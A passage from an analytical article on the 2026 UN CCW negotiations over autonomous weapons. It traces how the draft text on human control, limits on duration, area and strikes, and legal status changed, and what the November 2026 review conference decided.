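| Changes to the mission | A weapon cannot make significant ones without a person | Draft: "material" changes; the provision survived to the last evening |
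| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism that destroys or disables it | Draft: ability to deactivate or neutralise it |
| Weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Banned from use | Adopted report: no such ban, according to Brazil |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Deleted from the draft on 3 September |
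| Legal yardstick | International law, in particular IHL | Adopted report: international law applicable in armed conflict |

The label "context-appropriate" seems to have disappeared from the main requirement, but the idea behind it lasted longer. During the final session, the Chair's draft had a separate paragraph on the circumstances to consider when deciding how much control a weapon needs. According to a United Nations transcript, Canada said it wanted to keep the reference to context in that paragraph because context determines both the degree of control and whether people exercise it directly or indirectly.

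The limits on target type, duration and area became weaker. The ICRC pointed out that the relevant provision used the word "can", which meant that users had to be able to set such limits but did not necessarily have to set them. A munition with no timer would not comply, but one whose crew left the timer off might. The crew would then have to justify that choice under the ordinary rule of precautions. The ICRC also noted that the draft gave no maximum area or duration.

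The limits on area and time probably survived adoption in some form. Brazil did not name them when it later listed what the report had lost. The Chair also said the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, and lists measures for doing so.

Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC all asked the Chair to restore the limit on the number of strikes. The objection to this limit was that it merely duplicated the limit on scale, and the ICRC replied that a number gives commanders concrete guidance. The ICRC seems right. A commander who confines a mission to one valley and one hour has not decided whether to destroy two trucks or forty, and the harm to civilians may depend mainly on that number.

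The legal standard was a compromise. Israel wanted the draft to refer only to IHL, while Panama and Bangladesh wanted a wider reference that would include human rights law and other rules. Human Rights Watch (2026) also supported the wider wording. The Chair chose "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the preamble of the CCW, which every party has already accepted. The phrase covers more than IHL, but it does little to restrict police use of such weapons in peacetime.

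### Whose control it is

"Control and human judgment" reverses the order of the December phrase, "human judgement and control", and the order mattered to several delegations. In the December phrase, "human" applies to both nouns. Israel objected that this invites people to read the phrase as a demand for continuous control over the weapon. It said that people may exercise judgement through a system's design and operating parameters, mission planning and decisions about activation. Britain thought that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an army needs, and that keeping human judgement was the critical thing.

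Britain was replying to Portugal, which had said earlier that day that control must be inherently human. Human Rights Watch asked the Chair to add "human" to both nouns. Greece also preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercise control.

The change in wording makes little difference when an officer draws a geofence on a map, because a person has judged where the weapon may go and software enforces that decision. It matters more when software also draws the fence. An army could then say that the system was under control and that an officer had judged the arrangement good enough. The December wording would have made it easier to reply that no human controlled where the weapon went.

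States also disagreed about how long human control must last. One proposal, apparently from Ireland, would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operates. Singapore replied that this implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air-defence system, whose operators may have only seconds to react to an incoming threat. The example is a good argument against requiring a veto over every shot, but a weaker one against the proposal as worded, because a crew that cannot stop one interception may still be able to switch off the system when an airliner appears.

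The ICRC did not ask for constant control either. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not always require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, the law requires control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack. It considers all the listed measures necessary as a minimum for achieving this, though their details vary.

Canada disagreed about the measures, saying that they should depend on context and were neither existing nor cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared this reading and objected that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could turn essential safeguards into options.

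The disagreement matters in practice for a radar-hunting munition that has a target library and a geofence but keeps searching until its fuel runs out. For the ICRC, this munition lacks a required safeguard because its users cannot limit how long it operates. Canada could reasonably ask whether the other measures make up for this where the crew will use it, such as over empty sea.

### The last two days

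On the morning of 3 September the Chair circulated his revised draft and explained the biggest cut, a paragraph that told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the subject to possible future negotiations. The revised draft therefore had less on how such weapons spread. Armenia regretted that the draft did not deal with transfers and the risk that weapons would end up in other hands.

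Austria and Brazil also regretted the deletion but did not threaten to block the report. Switzerland called the revised draft "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. South Korea was ready to accept the draft as it stood.

Further cuts seem to have followed. The substantive part of Thursday's draft ran to at least paragraph 47. The recommendations come after that part, but by Friday evening Türkiye was citing them as paragraph 46, so at least two paragraphs had been removed or merged with others. Armenia had welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability on Thursday, but a week later Brazil complained that reliability was missing.

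Austria's account at a meeting the following week fits this. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria said that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. It nevertheless called the common understanding on core elements a considerable achievement and wanted to negotiate a protocol based on it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concludes that the report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

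The loss was limited, because the December text was itself cautious and states had accepted it only provisionally. Most of its prohibitions restated existing law, and it phrased its measures for human control as things that "should" be done. It did not require active oversight, since an army could rely on self-destruction instead of a person who could stop the weapon. But its ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit would have given lawyers a definite rule to apply, and the adopted report is weaker without it.

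### What Türkiye put on record

Before states adopted the report without a vote, Türkiye read out its conditions for joining the consensus. It said that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that "must" in the report refers to duties states already have, with each state following only those that bind it. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. It did not accept that the wording reflects settled customary law, and called the text a "technical reference".

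Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement do not set standards beyond existing IHL, and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On the provision about changes to the mission, it said that a weapon may still act autonomously within settings that a human has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. This is reasonable for navigation, but "self-protection" could cover much more, since a drone that returns fire has started attacking a new kind of target. Returning fire would be acceptable only if the settings that the person approved had allowed for it.

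Türkiye's interpretation does not bind other governments, but some shared its view of the text's legal status. Portugal had told the group that the group was neither negotiating a treaty nor developing new international law, and France had also said that the text was not a treaty. Türkiye differed in its view of the next step. France thought later work could refine the elements. Türkiye said they should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, although it also called them a solid basis for further work.

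### A ceiling without a clear floor

The text comes fairly close to an intermediate standard on paper. It makes human judgement part of lawful use and describes measures that go beyond switching a weapon on. Several of the states that joined the consensus ruled out requiring constant supervision. The ICRC's view of the law also allows for weapons that nobody controls directly.

States agreed much more firmly on the upper limit of required human control than on the lower limit. Singapore, Israel and Türkiye all said in some form that control need not be continuous, and no delegation had to accept a rule requiring continuous control. But Israel listed decisions about activation among the ways to exercise judgement, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. A government could combine those positions to argue that a careful decision to launch is enough.

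In the earlier example, a commander releases fifty munitions over a province for a week. If their target profile matches military trucks, and the commander has studied the province and honestly expects little civilian harm, the ICRC would still say that nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of such an attack. A state with a more permissive reading could answer that the commander exercised judgement, restricted the type of target and limited the area and duration, and the drafts contained no figure that would prove that state wrong.

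That commander's position would still be harder to defend with the text than without it. Someone would have to explain why a week was an acceptable duration and how the munitions would behave when civilians began using similar trucks. An army that took the report seriously would ask those questions before launch, but one that did not could quote the same report to answer its critics. The strength of the wording therefore matters more here than its subject. Changing "People can limit the duration" to "People must limit the duration to the time for which their information remains valid" would turn a description of a weapon's feature into a standard for its use.

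### Two more years

The GGE had recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions. Austria said another mandate for discussions would solve nothing.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two more ambitious plans. Seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. The total of 30 days would have equalled the time the GGE had needed to agree on the elements.

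The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. It kept Schialer's end date but not his draft protocol. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the group will keep drafting a document of rules until 2028. States did not agree to start negotiating a protocol, and they left the group to recommend whether the document should be legally binding. Jurist attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. Ziegler (2026) also describes a modest result in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

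The omission matters because a protocol, like the one on mines, binds the states that accept it. The new document could become a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. If the group makes its recommendation by consensus, as it did in September, any government can block a recommendation for binding rules.

The drafters can still make progress on the text's content before they settle its status. They could restore the limit on the number of strikes, replace "can" with "must", and say whether paragraph 25 includes a mine that detects tanks by sound. Each change would also need the agreement of states that removed wording from the text in the first week of September.
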